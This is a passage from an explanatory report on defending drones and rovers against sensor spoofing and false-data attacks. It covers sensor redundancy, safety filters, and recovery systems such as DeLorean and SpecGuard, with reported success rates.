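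If every failed sensor reliably reports that its reading is lost, a robot needs only $k+1$ sensors to tolerate $k$ failures, because it can ignore the failed ones and use any that remains. For example, a robot with two range sensors can still measure distance after losing one if it knows which one failed.

In simulated drone flights with the SpecGuard software, attacks on the barometer, which measures height from air pressure, never made the drone break a flight rule. Dash and colleagues explain that the software could calculate height from GPS and a downward-facing camera instead. This redundancy adds no cost if the sensors are already on board.

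The *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) combines readings from a drone's onboard sensors without assuming in advance that any of them is true, and adjusts the drone's commands to keep the flight safe. In experiments on a physical drone, an attack caused unsafe behaviour without the filter but not with it. The underlying proof is for linear systems, so the researchers applied it to a simplified model of the drone.

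A group of robots can also share trustworthy measurements. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) simulated a slow attack on the satellite navigation of a group of drones, only some of which had an independent position reference. Those drones kept their position error to about 0.45 metres. By measuring their distances to those drones, the others recovered positions they couldn't have found alone, with an error of 0.56 metres. This has so far been shown only in simulation.

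### Recovery software on drones and rovers

When no other sensor can supply the missing measurement, software can calculate a substitute from the robot's last trusted state and the commands sent since then. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) calls these substitutes virtual sensors. Its software detects an attack when the GPS readings don't match the drone's control actions, then uses predicted altitudes to bring the drone back to a safe height. The drone recovered slightly better when the software could identify the sensor giving false readings and keep using the others.

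In *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022) show the risk of discarding every sensor when only some are under attack. They attacked two of a drone's five sensor types during take-off and landing. An earlier recovery method ignored all five and relied on predictions instead. The drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10 and later landed 15 metres from its destination.

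The researchers' own software, DeLorean, identifies which sensors are giving false readings and replaces only those readings. The table compares it in simulation with the method that discards all sensor readings and with PID-Piper, which uses a learned model to correct the motor commands. A mission succeeded if the vehicle ended within 10 metres of its destination without crashing or stalling.

| Sensor types attacked | PID-Piper | Discards every sensor | DeLorean |
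|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 82% | 82% |

When all five sensors are false, DeLorean has none left to rely on and does the same as the method that discards everything. The success criterion is also loose. An error of 10 metres may be acceptable for a drone over a field, but it would put the delivery robot in the wrong room.

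DeLorean succeeded in 93% of cases across four real and two simulated vehicles. The researchers lacked the equipment to inject physical signals, so they added errors to the readings in software. The tests on real vehicles therefore covered the recovery but not the sensors' response to an attack. DeLorean used 5.5% to 9.2% more processor time on the real vehicles and an estimated 14% to 22% more battery, partly because the motors work harder during recovery.

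DeLorean needs a record of readings from before the attack. A slow GPS attack could go unnoticed for 15 to 18 seconds, so DeLorean keeps between 15 and 18.5 seconds of history, depending on the vehicle. It should easily fill a half-second gap in a sensor's readings. But if pulses arrive every few seconds and some go undetected, false readings could end up in that history.

SpecGuard, from the same laboratory, replaces the controller as well as the readings. When a detector flags an attack, a policy trained by reinforcement learning takes over. It was rewarded in training for following the mission's rules, such as staying above a minimum height and away from obstacles.

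Dash and colleagues tested it on a real drone and a real rover, with 20 missions each.

| Result over 20 missions | Drone | Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Successful recoveries | 90% | 100% |
| Missions that broke a rule | 10% | 5% |
| Collisions or crashes | 0 | 0 |
| Extra processor time | 15.3% | 13.7% |

In one comparison, the rover drove in a straight line beside an obstacle while the researchers attacked its gyroscope. It hit the obstacle after about five seconds without SpecGuard, but kept straight for the whole ten-second attack with it. The results are encouraging, but 20 successes out of 20 are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

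SpecGuard also shows that restoring the readings may not be enough. When the researchers fed its reconstructed readings to the original controller in simulation, the recovery rate was only 45.8%, compared with about 92% for the full system. The reconstructed readings still contained some error, and the original controller overreacted to it. SpecGuard did worse when two sensors gave false readings at once, breaking a mission rule in 24% of 600 simulated flights.

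Long interruptions remain difficult for software that relies on prediction. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) tested several methods on a version of CartPole with extra sensors. Those that relied on Kalman filter predictions performed worse when attacks were long or affected several sensors. The paper's own method, which also takes actions to learn which sensors are giving false readings, did much better, but its designers have not yet tested it on a real vehicle.

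Flight conditions also make detection harder. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) reports that vibration, temperature changes and electromagnetic interference can hide the signs of an attack on a small drone or cause false alarms. In tests with a simulated wind of 15 km/h, DeLorean wrongly diagnosed an attack in 5% of flights, while three simpler methods did so in 15% to 20%.

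If the detector misses an attack, recovery never starts. In the study by Erba and colleagues, current anomaly detectors for drones, including one that monitors communication with the sensors, did not detect the suspension of motion sensors. Recovery software also needs its own timer, because missing data can stop an autopilot's main loop.
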